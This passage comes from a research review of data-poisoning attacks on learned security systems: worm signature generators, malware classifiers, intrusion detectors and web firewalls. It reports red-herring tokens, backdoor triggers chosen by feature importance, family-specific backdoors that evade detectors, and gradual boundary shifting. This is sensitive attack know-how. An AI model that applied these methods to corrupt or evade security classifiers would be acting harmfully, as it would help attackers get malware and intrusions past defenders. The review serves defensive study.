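Every signature matches all the samples collected by then, and every sample is a real copy of the worm, but the three useless tokens still gave the worm three rounds in which the filter blocked nothing. The learner eventually finds a signature that works only because it keeps its old samples. If it learned only from the latest ones, the worm's author could put x, y and z back and repeat the attack.

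Real messages have room for many more red herrings. The researchers took an exploit that already needed 800 bytes of padding and filled it with 400 two-byte tokens. If the worm drops these one at a time, the signature is useless until the learner has collected about 400 samples. Each round lasts at least as long as it takes to generate and distribute a signature. At one minute per round, 400 tokens would last nearly seven hours.

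To drop tokens on time, the worm has to find out when a new signature is in force. A randomised version avoids this. Each copy includes each of α useless tokens with probability p, so some of them turn up in every sample by luck. After s samples, about α·p^s useless tokens are still in the signature, and the share of new copies that it misses is

1 − p^(α·p^s)

With 400 tokens and p = 0.995, a signature learned from 100 samples misses 70% of new copies, and one learned from 500 still misses 15%. Newsome and colleagues ran the learner on samples generated this way, and the results matched the formula. For a given number of samples s, the worm's author can maximise the miss rate by setting p to e^(−1/s), which makes the rate 1 − e^(−α/(e·s)), where α is the number of tokens. The author can therefore keep the same miss rate against twice as many samples by using twice as many tokens.

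The researchers also simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with 1,000 monitored addresses and instant distribution of signatures. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 computers, about 0.5%, before the learner had the five samples the researchers assumed it needed. The worm infected 330,000 with dropped red herrings and 305,000 with randomised ones.

The monitoring rate explains most of this. The simulated worm picks addresses at random, so between one captured sample and the next it reaches about one in a thousand of the computers still uninfected. Over 400 samples, it reaches 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, of the computers. With 10,000 monitored addresses, the same calculation gives about 4%, so faster collection helps the defender even when every sample is misleading.

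### Scoring tokens instead of requiring them

The Bayes signature resists red herrings. Useless tokens raise the worm's score, but Polygraph sets the threshold from innocuous traffic, so a copy of the worm without them still scores high enough to be blocked. This defense works only if the useless tokens don't occur in innocuous traffic.

In the correlated outlier attack, the worm's author finds tokens that occur together in one kind of legitimate request and puts a random few of them in each copy of the worm. If ten such tokens occur together in 5% of legitimate requests and each copy of the worm contains three, each token appears in 30% of worm samples, so the learner multiplies the odds of a worm by six for each one. The three tokens in a worm multiply the odds by 216, while the ten in a legitimate request multiply them by about 60 million.

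The worm's necessary tokens add to its own score, but in this example a threshold can catch the worm without also blocking that 5% of legitimate traffic only if those tokens occur in fewer than about one in 280,000 legitimate requests. More samples don't help, because the learner's frequency estimates are already correct. The researchers expected the attack to work on spam filters too, for instance with phrases typical of a job offer, but they did not test it.

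An attacker can also plant messages in the innocuous pool ahead of time. Polygraph's designers suggested filling the pool with traffic about a month old, to keep out messages planted after the attacker had found a flaw to exploit. But the attacker can send harmless messages containing the chosen tokens long before finding a flaw. The defender would correctly label these messages innocuous, and they would make the later attack easier to calibrate.

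### Deliberate noise

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, instead attacked the step that sorts suspicious traffic from the rest. Simpler sorting methods treat everything that reaches a decoy computer as suspicious, or everything from an address that has been scanning the network. The paper's simulated worm therefore sends a harmless fake message with each real one, and both end up in the suspicious pool.

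Each fake lacks the tokens that the exploit needs but shares some random strings with the worm copy it accompanies. When Polygraph groups similar samples, it tends to pair each copy with its own fake, and the resulting signature matches no other copy of the worm. To mislead the Bayes signature, the fakes also contain overlapping fragments of a phrase found in 5% to 20% of ordinary requests. Each fragment then adds to the score of a legitimate request that contains the whole phrase.

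Polygraph had worked even when up to 80% of the samples in its suspicious pool were ordinary noise. With one fake per worm copy, which made the pool 50% noise, the attack defeated all three signature types at once in 44% of runs with one pair of phrases and 20% of runs with another. With two fakes per copy, the rates were 62% and 85%. In a separate test of the Bayes signature with one fake per copy, the highest threshold that still caught the worm blocked about 12% of harmless requests. The researchers wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original wasn't public.

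Although the defender's own system labels the fakes, this attack is not self-poisoning because those labels are false. A monitor that checks whether a message takes control of the server would reject the fakes, but it would accept every sample in a red herring attack because all of them are real infection attempts.

### How many mistakes an adversary can force

Polygraph's conjunction learner was easy to mislead. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that no algorithm of this kind can entirely avoid being misled.

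In their model, the true signature is a conjunction of c tokens. The adversary surrounds each one with lookalikes, so that the learner has r equally plausible candidates for it, including the real one. That makes r^c possible signatures. The learner classifies one message at a time, finds out the right answer and updates. An adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least

c · log₂ r

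mistakes. Roughly, the adversary can choose messages on which the remaining candidates split evenly, so each mistake rules out only half of them. A learner that makes random choices still makes at least half as many mistakes on average. An older algorithm called Winnow comes close to the limit, with a bound of c · (log r + log c).

An exploit with two necessary tokens and 200 lookalikes for each has 400 red herrings and r = 201. The general bound is about 15 mistakes, but the conjunction learner makes 400 because it requires every shared token so that it never blocks a harmless message. For learners with that restriction, Venkataraman and colleagues proved a bound of c · (r − 1), which is exactly 400 here. A learner that must never miss a worm makes at least r^c − 1 false alarms, or 40,400. Red herrings therefore do the most damage to defenders who can tolerate only one of the two kinds of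 error.

Most of the assumptions favour the defender: all labels are correct, the learner updates after every mistake, and the true signature never changes. If the adversary could change the signature, the mistakes might never end. However, the adversary must know which features the learner uses and be able to find convincing lookalikes.

The bound also shrinks when the worm's necessary tokens rarely occur together in normal traffic, provided the learner only has to be right about worms and about messages that regularly occur. Suppose a signature has ten tokens, normal traffic never contains more than five of them together, and r is again 201. For learners that add up weighted features, the minimum falls from about 77 mistakes to about 8. But a low minimum doesn't guarantee that any particular learner will do well. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997) compared two learners that add up weighted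 features in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*. An adversary could force the Perceptron, a simple forerunner of neural networks, into a number of mistakes proportional to the number of features, whereas Winnow's mistakes grow only with the logarithm of that number.

### From byte strings to trained classifiers

All these attacks succeeded against research prototypes. According to Newsome and colleagues, nobody had widely deployed an automatic generator of worm signatures by 2006. Some researchers kept improving the byte-pattern approach. Hamsa, a successor to Polygraph, stops adding tokens once a signature causes few enough false alarms, so it leaves out many red herrings. In the randomised attack with 400 tokens and 100 samples, it missed 5% of new copies, while Polygraph missed 70%. Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues built LISABETH, another generator that looks for the unchanging bytes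 in traffic.

*Paragraph* recommended either algorithms with proven limits on their mistakes or analysis of what a message does to the program it attacks. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) took the second approach in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*. Their method derives the signature from the flaw that a sample exploits, so it leaves out any token that plays no part in triggering the flaw, however many samples contain it. Such analysis requires the defender to run the vulnerable software, which is harder to set up than a network monitor.

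The marketplace with the orchid photographs has no equivalent of the vulnerable program, so it can't run a photograph to find out whether the blue cloth matters.

Dropping one red herring at a time would probably not work on a modern image or malware classifier, because such models weigh many features together without requiring all of them. The Bayes signature didn't require every token either, but it resisted red herrings because it scored each token separately, so an extra token didn't lower the scores of the necessary ones. Most modern classifiers fit all their weights jointly, so the blue cloth can reduce what the model learns about petals. A smuggler who later removes the cloth then benefits in a way that the worm's author could not against the Bayes signature.

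## Malware classifiers trained on submitted files

Malware authors can attack a modern classifier without giving its owner any malware. They supply harmless programs that share an unusual feature, and the owner trains the classifier on them as examples of harmless software. They then put the same feature into a malicious program to get it classified as harmless. The green cloth in the marketplace example would work the same way. The smuggler in that example loses sixty listings, but malware authors avoid such a loss because they give away only harmless files.

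### From a public upload page to a training set

Many antivirus products use a classifier to check a program before it runs. The classifier usually relies on static features, which come from the file itself, such as its size or the permissions it requests. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) reports that training such a classifier takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom-built programs and many versions of popular ones.

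Security companies therefore get many of their files from threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a file to these platforms, which scan it with a pool of antivirus engines. The companies acquire the files and their labels, sometimes add a smaller set they have vetted themselves, and train on the result. They also collect files from their customers' computers and from decoy machines (Yang, Chen and colleagues, *Jigsaw Puzzle*, 2022).

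The labels depend on how many antivirus engines flag a file. Yang, Chen and colleagues, for instance, labelled an app malicious if at least four engines flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. An attacker who uploads a harmless program can expect it to be labelled benign, and can check this in advance. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them.

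Companies have to repeat this collection because malware developers find new flaws to exploit and rewrite old programs to avoid detection. Researchers call this kind of change concept drift.

### What is scarce among millions of files

A company with millions of files can still have very few from a particular family, or group of related malware, and it has none from a family that has just appeared. The Android dataset that Yang, Chen and colleagues used contains 14,775 malicious apps from 400 families. Thirteen families account for 80% of the apps, so the other 387 have fewer than eight apps each on average.

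Analysts' time is also scarce. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) simulated a company that received 6,212 Windows programs in a month and could examine 500 of them, about 8%, by hand.

The attacks in these studies put their poison in the benign class, which is usually the largest, so the poison is a tiny share of that class. The attacker benefits instead from a shortage of malware that carries the trigger. The company probably has none before the attack, just as the marketplace had no pictures with blue cloth, so it has nothing to contradict the attacker's files.

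### FAIL and StingRay

An attacker's rehearsal on a substitute model is only as good as its knowledge of the real one. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, measure an attacker's strength in four ways, whose initials form the name of their FAIL model:

- Features: how many of the features the classifier uses are known to the attacker.
- Algorithm: how much it knows about the learning method and its settings.
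- Instances: how many of the training examples it has.
- Leverage: which features it can change.

They tested these limits with their own attack, StingRay, which uses no trigger. The attacker wants the detector to pass one malicious app, which it leaves unchanged. The attacker finds harmless apps that resemble the malicious one and adds a few of its features to them, such as a permission to read the state of the phone's Wi-Fi. The altered apps still do nothing harmful, so "benign" remains the right label. The attacker adds them to its own copy of the training data and discards any that noticeably damage the substitute model's other predictions. It continues until the substitute passes the malicious app or the poison runs out.

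Suciu and colleagues attacked a reconstruction of Drebin, an Android malware detector that describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features. They ran 1,717 attacks with full knowledge of the detector and allowed each one up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Half the attacks succeeded, using 77 poisoned apps on average, and the detector kept 99% of its former performance. Most of the failed attacks reached the 425-app limit, perhaps because the malicious app was too unlike any harmless one.

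An attacker who knew only 20% or 60% of the features succeeded at most 12% of the time. Success also fell when the attacker could change only the features in an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions. In another test, StingRay targeted a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The system took some features from Twitter, where attackers can post, and others from public databases that they cannot edit. Only 6% of those attacks succeeded. Keeping features secret and using sources that outsiders cannot influence therefore seem to protect a classifier better than keeping its algorithm secret.

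Suciu and colleagues trained only on a research dataset, but they tested the labelling step on a real service by submitting 19,632 altered apps to VirusTotal. They set aside 7,785 because antivirus engines had probably begun to flag the original apps after the dataset was created. 89% of the remaining 11,847 still came back as benign. The other 11% would have worked against the attacker, since a detector trained to treat them as malicious would be more likely to catch the malicious app they resembled.

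Three existing or adapted defences did little to protect the Android detector:

- RONI (reject on negative impact) removes training examples that reduce a model's accuracy. It often ran out of time, and it corrected none of the 97 attacks on which it finished.
- A targeted version of RONI looks for examples that affect one known mistake. It corrected 15% of the attacks, but the owner must already know which app the detector got wrong.
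- Micromodels trains small models on separate periods of data and lets them vote on each example. It rejected the entire training set.

RONI in both forms looks for individual examples that do noticeable harm, and StingRay spreads its effect over dozens of them.

### Choosing a trigger by feature importance

StingRay protects a single app, so an attacker with a new app has to start again, whereas a backdoor can protect any malware to which the attacker adds the trigger. Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, which explains a model's decision on a file by dividing the model's score among the features. A positive value means that the feature pushed the score towards "malicious", and a negative one towards "benign". Adding up a feature's values over many files shows how much it matters and in which direction.

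The researchers used these totals in two ways. Their independent strategy takes the most influential features and gives each a value that is rare or only weakly associated with either malware or harmless software. Almost no real program has the resulting combination, so genuine files do little to offset the poisoned ones. The combined strategy starts with the feature that points most strongly towards "benign" and picks a value common among harmless files. It then repeats the process for the next feature, using only the files that have this value. Some real harmless programs therefore already contain the finished trigger, which makes it harder to spot.

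In both cases the attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs, lets the platform label them, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The main experiments used EMBER, a dataset of features from Windows programs with 300,000 harmless and 300,000 malicious training files. Poisoning 6,000 harmless files, 1% of the training set, with a trigger of eight features made a classifier built from decision trees miss more than 97% of the triggered malware. With 1,500 poisoned files, it still missed more than half. Its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

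These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In a real Windows program, most of the 2,351 features are hard to control, and the researchers' tool could change only 17 of them. The table shows how the attack on the decision-tree classifier weakened as the researchers restricted the attacker. Every row has 1% of the training set poisoned.

| What the attacker knows | Features it can change | Triggered malware missed |
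|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | More than 97% |
| A substitute model only | All | About 82% |
| Everything | 17 | 44% |
| The model's answers to its queries | 17 | 55% |
| A substitute model only | 17 | 45% |
| A substitute model and 20% of the data | 17 | About 11% |

The figures from 44% to 55% come from separate experiments, so their order means little. The attack in the last row also used the stealthier combined strategy, which accounts for some of the drop. Even so, losing control of the features weakened the attack far more than losing access to the model did, which fits what Suciu and colleagues found about leverage. An attacker can make up for some of this with more files. Poisoning 2% of the training set brought the 17-feature attack with full knowledge close to the result in the first row, and at 4% the weakest attacker got about 40% of its malware through.

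The method also worked on other file types. At a 1.5% poisoning rate, a PDF classifier missed 79% of malware containing the trigger, and an Android classifier missed 57% at a 2% rate.

To check whether the labels would stay correct, Severi and colleagues altered real Windows programs and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. Every harmless program they managed to alter kept its benign label, and two commercial antivirus engines also classified these programs as benign. Only 61% to 66% of the altered malware samples still behaved maliciously. As with StingRay, these checks covered the labelling step, and the models were trained on research datasets.

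They then reduced each file to its 32 most important features and tried three filters on the poisoned training data. The best was Isolation Forest, which looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest. Against the independent strategy, it found all 6,000 poisoned files but also flagged about 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones, and the classifiers again caught 99% or more of the triggered malware. Against the combined strategy, it found only about 200 poisoned files. When it used every feature instead of the 32, it found about 1% of the poisoned files, even in cases where it had done well before.

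This stealth makes the attack less effective. Against the decision-tree classifier with 17 changeable features, the combined trigger got only 17% of the malware through, compared with 41% and 44% for the two independent triggers. Rare feature values help the attacker because few other training files have them, but they also make the attacker's files easier to spot.

### A backdoor for one malware family

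A trigger that protects all malware also changes the model substantially, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. Yang, Chen and colleagues showed this with MNTD, a detector trained on thousands of backdoored and clean models to tell them apart. It scored 0.919 on the attack by Severi and colleagues, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But malware authors have little reason to protect anyone else's malware, so Yang, Chen and colleagues designed Jigsaw Puzzle, a backdoor that protects only the attacker's own malware family.

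Programs by the same author usually share traits, and Jigsaw Puzzle computes a trigger that changes the model's answer only in combination with those traits. The attacker trains a substitute model and alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the substitute on poisoned data, aiming for a trigger that gets the attacker's own malware classified as harmless but doesn't change how other malware or harmless apps are classified. The attacker then adds the trigger to randomly chosen harmless apps and submits them.

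The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training set, about 100 harmless apps in 100,000, and tested ten families. The table shows six of them.

| Family | Apps in the dataset | Own malware missed | Other malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 98% | 18% |
| Mobisec | 48 | 98% | 23% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95% | 50% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 93% | 9% |
| Revmob | 631 | 86% | 62% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74% | 12% |

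Small families did not always do better. Two, with 60 and 65 apps, reached only about 80%. Airpush's low result is probably due less to its size than to the many malicious features in its apps, which a small trigger may not outweigh. The trigger protected other malware most often when the attacker's family resembled it, as Tencentprotect did.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether it helps a company to have its own samples of the malware family. They added about two-thirds of the family's apps to the training data, correctly labelled as malicious and without the trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 93% to 88% for Leadbolt and from 95% to 89% for Tencentprotect, but rose slightly for Mobisec. The classifier can learn from these samples to recognise the family without the trigger, but not how to classify apps that contain it. A correctly labelled malicious app with the trigger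 would counteract the poison directly, but the company is unlikely to have one until the attacker has started using the backdoor.

The attack can work with limited knowledge of the training data and the model. An attacker with 10% of the training data got 95% of its Mobisec apps past the classifier, but only 75% of its Leadbolt apps and 49% of its Tencentprotect apps. Substitute models of a different size from the real one worked nearly as well as identical ones.

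MNTD scored 0.96 on a backdoor for all malware in the same dataset, but no higher than 0.56 on Jigsaw Puzzle. STRIP, which blends an input with other samples to see whether a trigger dominates the model's output, had its score fall from 0.80 to below 0.49. Activation Clustering, which looks for separate groups in the model's internal responses to each class, flagged clean and poisoned models similarly. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small change that could act as a trigger, but the changes it found were about the same size in clean and poisoned models.

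All these experiments used a research collection of apps from 2015 and 2016. To check that the trigger could exist in a working app, the researchers limited it to features they could add with pieces of code from harmless apps, and took into account the other features this code brought with it. With this limit, the success rates were 93% for Mobisec, 79% for Leadbolt and 92% for Tencentprotect. The researchers split the apps into training and test sets at random instead of by date, to exclude the effect of changes in malware over time. The results therefore don't show how long such a backdoor would last as the company retrains on newer files.

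### When the classifier picks files for analysts

Companies cannot ask experts to label every new file, so many methods for dealing with drift use active learning, in which the system chooses the files whose labels should improve it most. *A Novel Active Learning Approach to Label One Million Unknown Malware Variants* (2025) reports a 98.9% to 99.9% reduction in human labelling. *CITADEL* (2025), which also uses active learning, selects files that are close to the boundary between malicious and benign, have unusual features, or are classified with low confidence.

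An attacker can write harmless programs that fit this description. Suppose the attacker adds 100 of them to the 6,212 programs in the simulated month, and analysts have time to label 500. If the analysts pick files at random, they will label about eight of the attacker's programs, or 1.6% of the batch. If the system ranks all 100 among the 500 most unusual, they will label every one, or 20% of the batch. Active learning can therefore concentrate poison much as class-balanced sampling does, although here the effect depends on how well the attacker predicts the ranking.

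Yang, Lie and Papernot studied the later part of this process. Their simulated company has a malware classifier and a separate drift detector, which ranks new files by how far they depart from the training data. The attacker knows 10% of the original training files and uses them to build a substitute model and compute a trigger. The attacker then adds the trigger to harmless programs, and the company retrains both systems on the ones the detector ranks highest. The researchers assume that analysts label these files correctly but don't have time to notice the trigger.

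When the attacker later releases malware with the trigger, the classifier must label it benign and the drift detector must leave it out of the 500 files sent to analysts. The trigger should therefore look unusual before retraining and ordinary afterwards.

The researchers also measured how often the same trigger fooled a classifier trained without poison. The table compares the two results for the classifier alone, using triggers the attacker computed on a substitute classifier.

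| Dataset | Size of trigger | Missed without poisoning | Missed after poisoning | Poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (Bodmas) | Small | 78% | 86% | 1,000 |
| Windows (Bodmas) | Large | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Android (AndroZoo) | 50 features | 72% | 88% | 4,000 |
| Android (AndroZoo) | 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% | 4,000 |

The larger triggers already made an unpoisoned classifier miss nearly all the malware, so poisoning could add little. With the smaller triggers, poisoning raised the success rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. A high success rate after poisoning can therefore overstate the effect of the poisoning, unless researchers also test the trigger on an unpoisoned classifier.

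With the drift detector added, more poison sometimes made the whole attack less successful. Some of the detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file into a short code and then reconstructs the file from it. The network has to give different files different codes, and there is limited room near the centre of the benign class. As harmless files with the trigger fill that area, the network learns to place such files farther out, and malware with the trigger moves out with them. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, the average distance from the benign centre doubled, from 1.15 to 2.33, as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance on the same data fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so a company could not rely on this effect.

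The experiment used two research datasets, and the researchers assumed that every file added in retraining came from the attacker. They added up to 4,000 poisoned files to the Android data, nearly as many as the 4,103 genuine apps in the month they simulated. In practice, analysts would also have to examine new malware families and unusual but harmless software, which would leave them less time for the attacker's programs.

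## Intrusion detectors and web firewalls retrained on live traffic

An intrusion detector inspects the traffic crossing a network and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. Many owners retrain the detector on the traffic it has recorded, so an attacker can sometimes poison it just by sending traffic to the network. Malware authors, by contrast, have to get their files onto a platform where security companies collect samples.

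### How traffic becomes training data

One common type of intrusion detector, the anomaly detector, learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Antidote* that attackers may manipulate the training data so that the detector misses later attacks. The other common type is a classifier trained on examples of both normal traffic and attacks.

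Many detectors work from flow records, which summarize each connection by its duration, the number of packets and bytes, and the gaps between packets. Anyone who opens a connection influences these numbers, for instance by sending more data or pausing longer.

Attack traffic is harder to collect than normal traffic. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a review by Alatwi and Morisset (2021), mentions a lack of real malicious traffic, which leads some researchers to generate artificial examples. Others stage attacks. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a standard research dataset, 50 machines attacked a mock organisation with 420 computers and 30 servers, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2018*.

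The dataset has about 16.2 million records. The class shares in the table come from *Detecting cybersecurity attacks across different network features and learners*, and the last column applies the poison-share formula to them.

| Traffic | Share of dataset | Records (approx.) | Poisoned records needed for 10% of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 83.07% | 13,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Distributed denial of service | 7.786% | 1,264,000 | 140,000 |
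| Denial of service | 4.031% | 654,000 | 73,000 |
| Brute force (password guessing) | 2.347% | 381,000 | 42,000 |
| Botnet | 1.763% | 286,000 | 32,000 |
| Infiltration | 0.997% | 162,000 | 18,000 |
| Web attack | 0.006% | 1,000 | 110 |

Smaller datasets have even fewer examples of rare attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (*BEBP*, 2018) trained detectors on 6,472 records from KDDCUP99, an older benchmark. Only 32 of those records showed a "user-to-root" attack, in which an ordinary user gains full control of a computer.

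Most attackers in this field poison the benign class, as malware authors do, and benefit from the shortage of attack records.

### Moving the boundary a little at a time

Suppose a detector looks only at how many connections a computer opens per minute. In the training data, normal computers open at most 100 and attacking ones open at least 200, so the detector puts its boundary halfway, at 150. The attacker opens 149 harmless connections a minute. The owner correctly records this as normal, and the next model puts its boundary halfway between 149 and 200, at about 175. The attacker then sends harmless traffic at 174, and the next retraining moves the boundary to 187. An attack slowed to 180 connections a minute would have set off the first detector but does not set off the third.

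The recorded attacks at 200 keep the boundary from moving past 200. A recorded attack at 180 would keep it below 180, but the owner may have no such recording for a rare type of attack.

Li and colleagues automated this process and called it chronic poisoning. Their program takes samples from the edge of the normal data and shifts them outwards until they are just inside the boundary. The owner adds these samples to the training set and retrains, and the program starts again with the new model. The attacker cannot change labels or existing records. Rubinstein and colleagues had already proposed a similar slow attack called Boiling Frog.

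The researchers ran 15 rounds of poisoning against six learning methods, limiting each batch to 7% of the size of the training set. The table shows accuracy on KDDCUP99 for three of the methods. The second column is calculated by assuming that every batch reached the 7% limit.

| Retraining rounds | Poison in training data, at most | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Linear support vector machine |
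|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 29% | 61% | 93% | 93% |
| 10 | 49% | 43% | 87% | 88% |
| 15 | 64% | 37% | 81% | 73% |

About 29% of the test records were normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 29%, close to what Naive Bayes scored.

Each batch was small, but the simulated owner kept all the poison and added no genuine traffic between rounds, so by the end most of the training set could have come from the attacker. A real network would keep recording its own users' traffic, which would dilute each batch.

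The attack also relied on knowing the training data. Alatwi and Morisset describe a similar later attack that needs only a few labelled records, which it expands into an artificial training set for a substitute model. Li and colleagues changed the numbers in each record directly, so their experiment does not show that a real connection could produce those numbers, or that an analyst would agree the connection was harmless. The experiment supports the idea that repeated retraining can move a decision boundary a long way, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could do this.

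*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) calculated how far an attacker can shift a detector that also keeps learning from genuine traffic. The detector takes the average of past web requests as its centre and flags any request too far from it. Each request the attacker gets accepted pulls the centre towards the planned attack, while genuine requests pull it back, so the attacker's share of the traffic limits how far the centre can move. For 20 real exploits, the attacker would need between 5% and 20% of all traffic, and an attack with less than the required share is certain to fail.

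The paper describes this much traffic as far too expensive on a popular site. An attacker needs fewer requests on a quiet site, where reaching 5% takes about 53 added requests if the site receives 1,000 genuine ones, compared with about 53,000 on a site that receives a million.

Some detectors also store a sample of old traffic, called a replay buffer, and reuse it in every update so that they don't forget what they learned earlier. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that poison in the buffer affects every later update, so an attacker may not have to send it again.

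### Backdoors made of extra connections

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that plants a backdoor instead of shifting a boundary. It adapts the feature-importance method that Severi had used on malware, but gives the attacker much less control. The attacker can add connections but cannot alter or remove existing ones or change any label.

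Each training example in the main experiment summarises one computer's connections over 30 seconds. A burst of extra connections changes the totals in that summary, and the resulting combination of totals is the trigger. The attacker adds the burst to benign traffic before retraining and to botnet traffic afterwards. This requires software that can make connections on the monitored network, which in practice probably means at least one infected computer.

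The researchers used botnet traffic recorded on a university network. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, a decision-tree classifier missed up to 70% of the botnet traffic that carried the trigger. With 1% poisoned, it missed 95%. The attack was less effective against a neural network, and much less effective when an autoencoder chose the network's features. Against that version, the attack succeeded 7% of the time with 1% of the examples poisoned and 63% of the time with 10% poisoned. Isolation Forest, the filter that had caught some of the poisoned malware files, found almost none of the poisoned traffic, even though the researchers had trained it on clean examples.

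The simplest trigger consists of connections copied from botnet traffic. Severi and colleagues assume that the owner would still label the affected examples benign. An owner who traced the connections to an infected computer might instead label everything that computer sent as malicious, and the same connections would make the botnet easier to detect. The researchers also generated less conspicuous connections, which worked at least as well against the neural network.

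*TrapFlow* (2024) describes a clearer case of self-poisoning, in which the poisoner is a defender protecting users. Someone who watches encrypted web traffic can often use the pattern of packets to guess which page a person is visiting. To build a classifier for this, the snooper visits pages, records the traffic and labels each recording with the page's name. The labels are always correct, and the defender cannot influence them.

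The defender adds a trigger pattern to the traffic of one page, such as Google's. At first, this causes the snooper's classifier to make mistakes. If the snooper then retrains it on new recordings, the classifier learns to associate the trigger with Google. The defender can then add the trigger to YouTube traffic to make it look like a visit to Google. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the snooper's model.

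The order of events matters because the trigger gives the snooper a reason to retrain. The snooper may have thousands of recordings of Google, but none with the new pattern until it collects the defender's. So a self-poisoner may be able to create a data shortage as well as exploit one.

### Firewall rules learned from live requests

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a website. Most look for signatures of known attacks. Others use an allowlist, which describes the legitimate input for each form field, and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) presents a system that learns an allowlist from live traffic, and tests what happens when some of that traffic is malicious.

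The attacker in the first test only sends requests. The researchers assume that each poisoned request has already passed the existing firewall unflagged and received a normal response, because the system doesn't learn from blocked requests. This is plausible, since 5 of 11 disguised attacks in a separate test got past a widely used set of signature rules at its recommended setting.

The researchers trained the system on 990 legitimate entries for the username field of DVWA, a deliberately insecure website for security practice. They used no protection against poisoning, added malicious requests and then tested the resulting rule against ten attack strings. The table shows their percentages converted into numbers of requests.

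| Poison in training data | Poisoned requests (approx.) | Attack strings admitted | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% | Resilient |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% | Degraded |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% | Broken |
| 1% | 10 | 100% | Broken |

The figures for 0.2% and 0.5% are averages of three runs. In an earlier trial of the same kind, the poisoned rules blocked no legitimate usernames, so an owner who watched only for user complaints would not have noticed the poisoning.

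Such a small number of requests is enough because the unprotected system seems to allow a special character after it has appeared once. If one appearance is all it takes, the number of clean entries hardly matters, and a field that receives many requests would be about as easy to poison as one that receives few. Polygraph's strictest worm signatures had the opposite weakness, since they required every token that the samples shared.

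The labels in this test are wrong because the system treats an attack as legitimate if nothing stopped it. But the attacker may not need to send attacks. "O'Brien" is a legitimate username, and it contains an apostrophe, a character that many database attacks use. Enough harmless entries like this would presumably teach the system the same rule, and a human reviewer would have no reason to object to them.

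### What trust filtering recovers and costs

WAPP's defence uses up to seven signals to decide what the system may learn, and it needs no starting set of verified traffic. Some signals discard individual requests, such as those the firewall has flagged or those that produced an error. Others prevent the system from writing a rule until it has at least 50 observations from at least 50 addresses, and one checks whether activity is spread over at least 12 hours. An optional signal limits how much any one address can contribute. The last, a frequency floor, allows a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values for that field.

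The researchers tested the filter on 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests to a second practice website. Without the filter, 8 of the 11 rules the system wrote accepted at least one attack. The researchers calculated a resilience score from the share of such rules and the share of attacks admitted. The score rose from 53% to 90% when the filter used all seven signals. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%.

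Part of this gain came from poison that was easy to spot, because the firewall had flagged some of the requests, whereas the first test assumed it flagged none. The frequency floor contributed the most. It raised the score to 74% on its own, although it discarded no requests, and it was the only signal whose removal from the full set lowered the score.

When the researchers repeated the username test with the defence switched on, the system admitted no attack strings at any poisoning level up to 10%, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. In a field for free-text comments, it blocked every legitimate comment tested. The defence's 90% floor rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" because fewer than 90% of comments contain a comma or an exclamation mark.

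A lower floor blocks fewer users. The table shows how many of 43 realistic usernames the system blocked at each setting. The last column gives the number of poisoned entries needed to get a new character past the floor, assuming every poisoned entry contains the character and none of the 990 clean entries do.

| Frequency floor | Legitimate usernames blocked | Poisoned entries needed |
|---|---|---|
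| 90% | 28 of 43 | 8,910 |
| 70% | 28 of 43 | 2,310 |
| 45% | 28 of 43 | 810 |
| 20% | 13 of 43 | 248 |
| 10% | 0 of 43 | 110 |

At 10%, the rule still blocked all 13 genuine attacks in this test, but the training data contained no poison. The researchers also simulated an attacker who used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours to satisfy the other signals. The attacker's chosen character reached a frequency of at most 50%, which was too low for the 90% floor but would have cleared any of the three lowest floors in the table.

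The floor also makes scarcity matter again, because an attacker needs fewer poisoned entries to reach it when a field has fewer clean ones. If a field has 40 clean entries, five poisoned ones are enough to meet a 10% floor, and 360 are enough to meet a 90% floor. The rule requiring 50 observations offers little extra protection here, because the attacker's entries count towards the 50.

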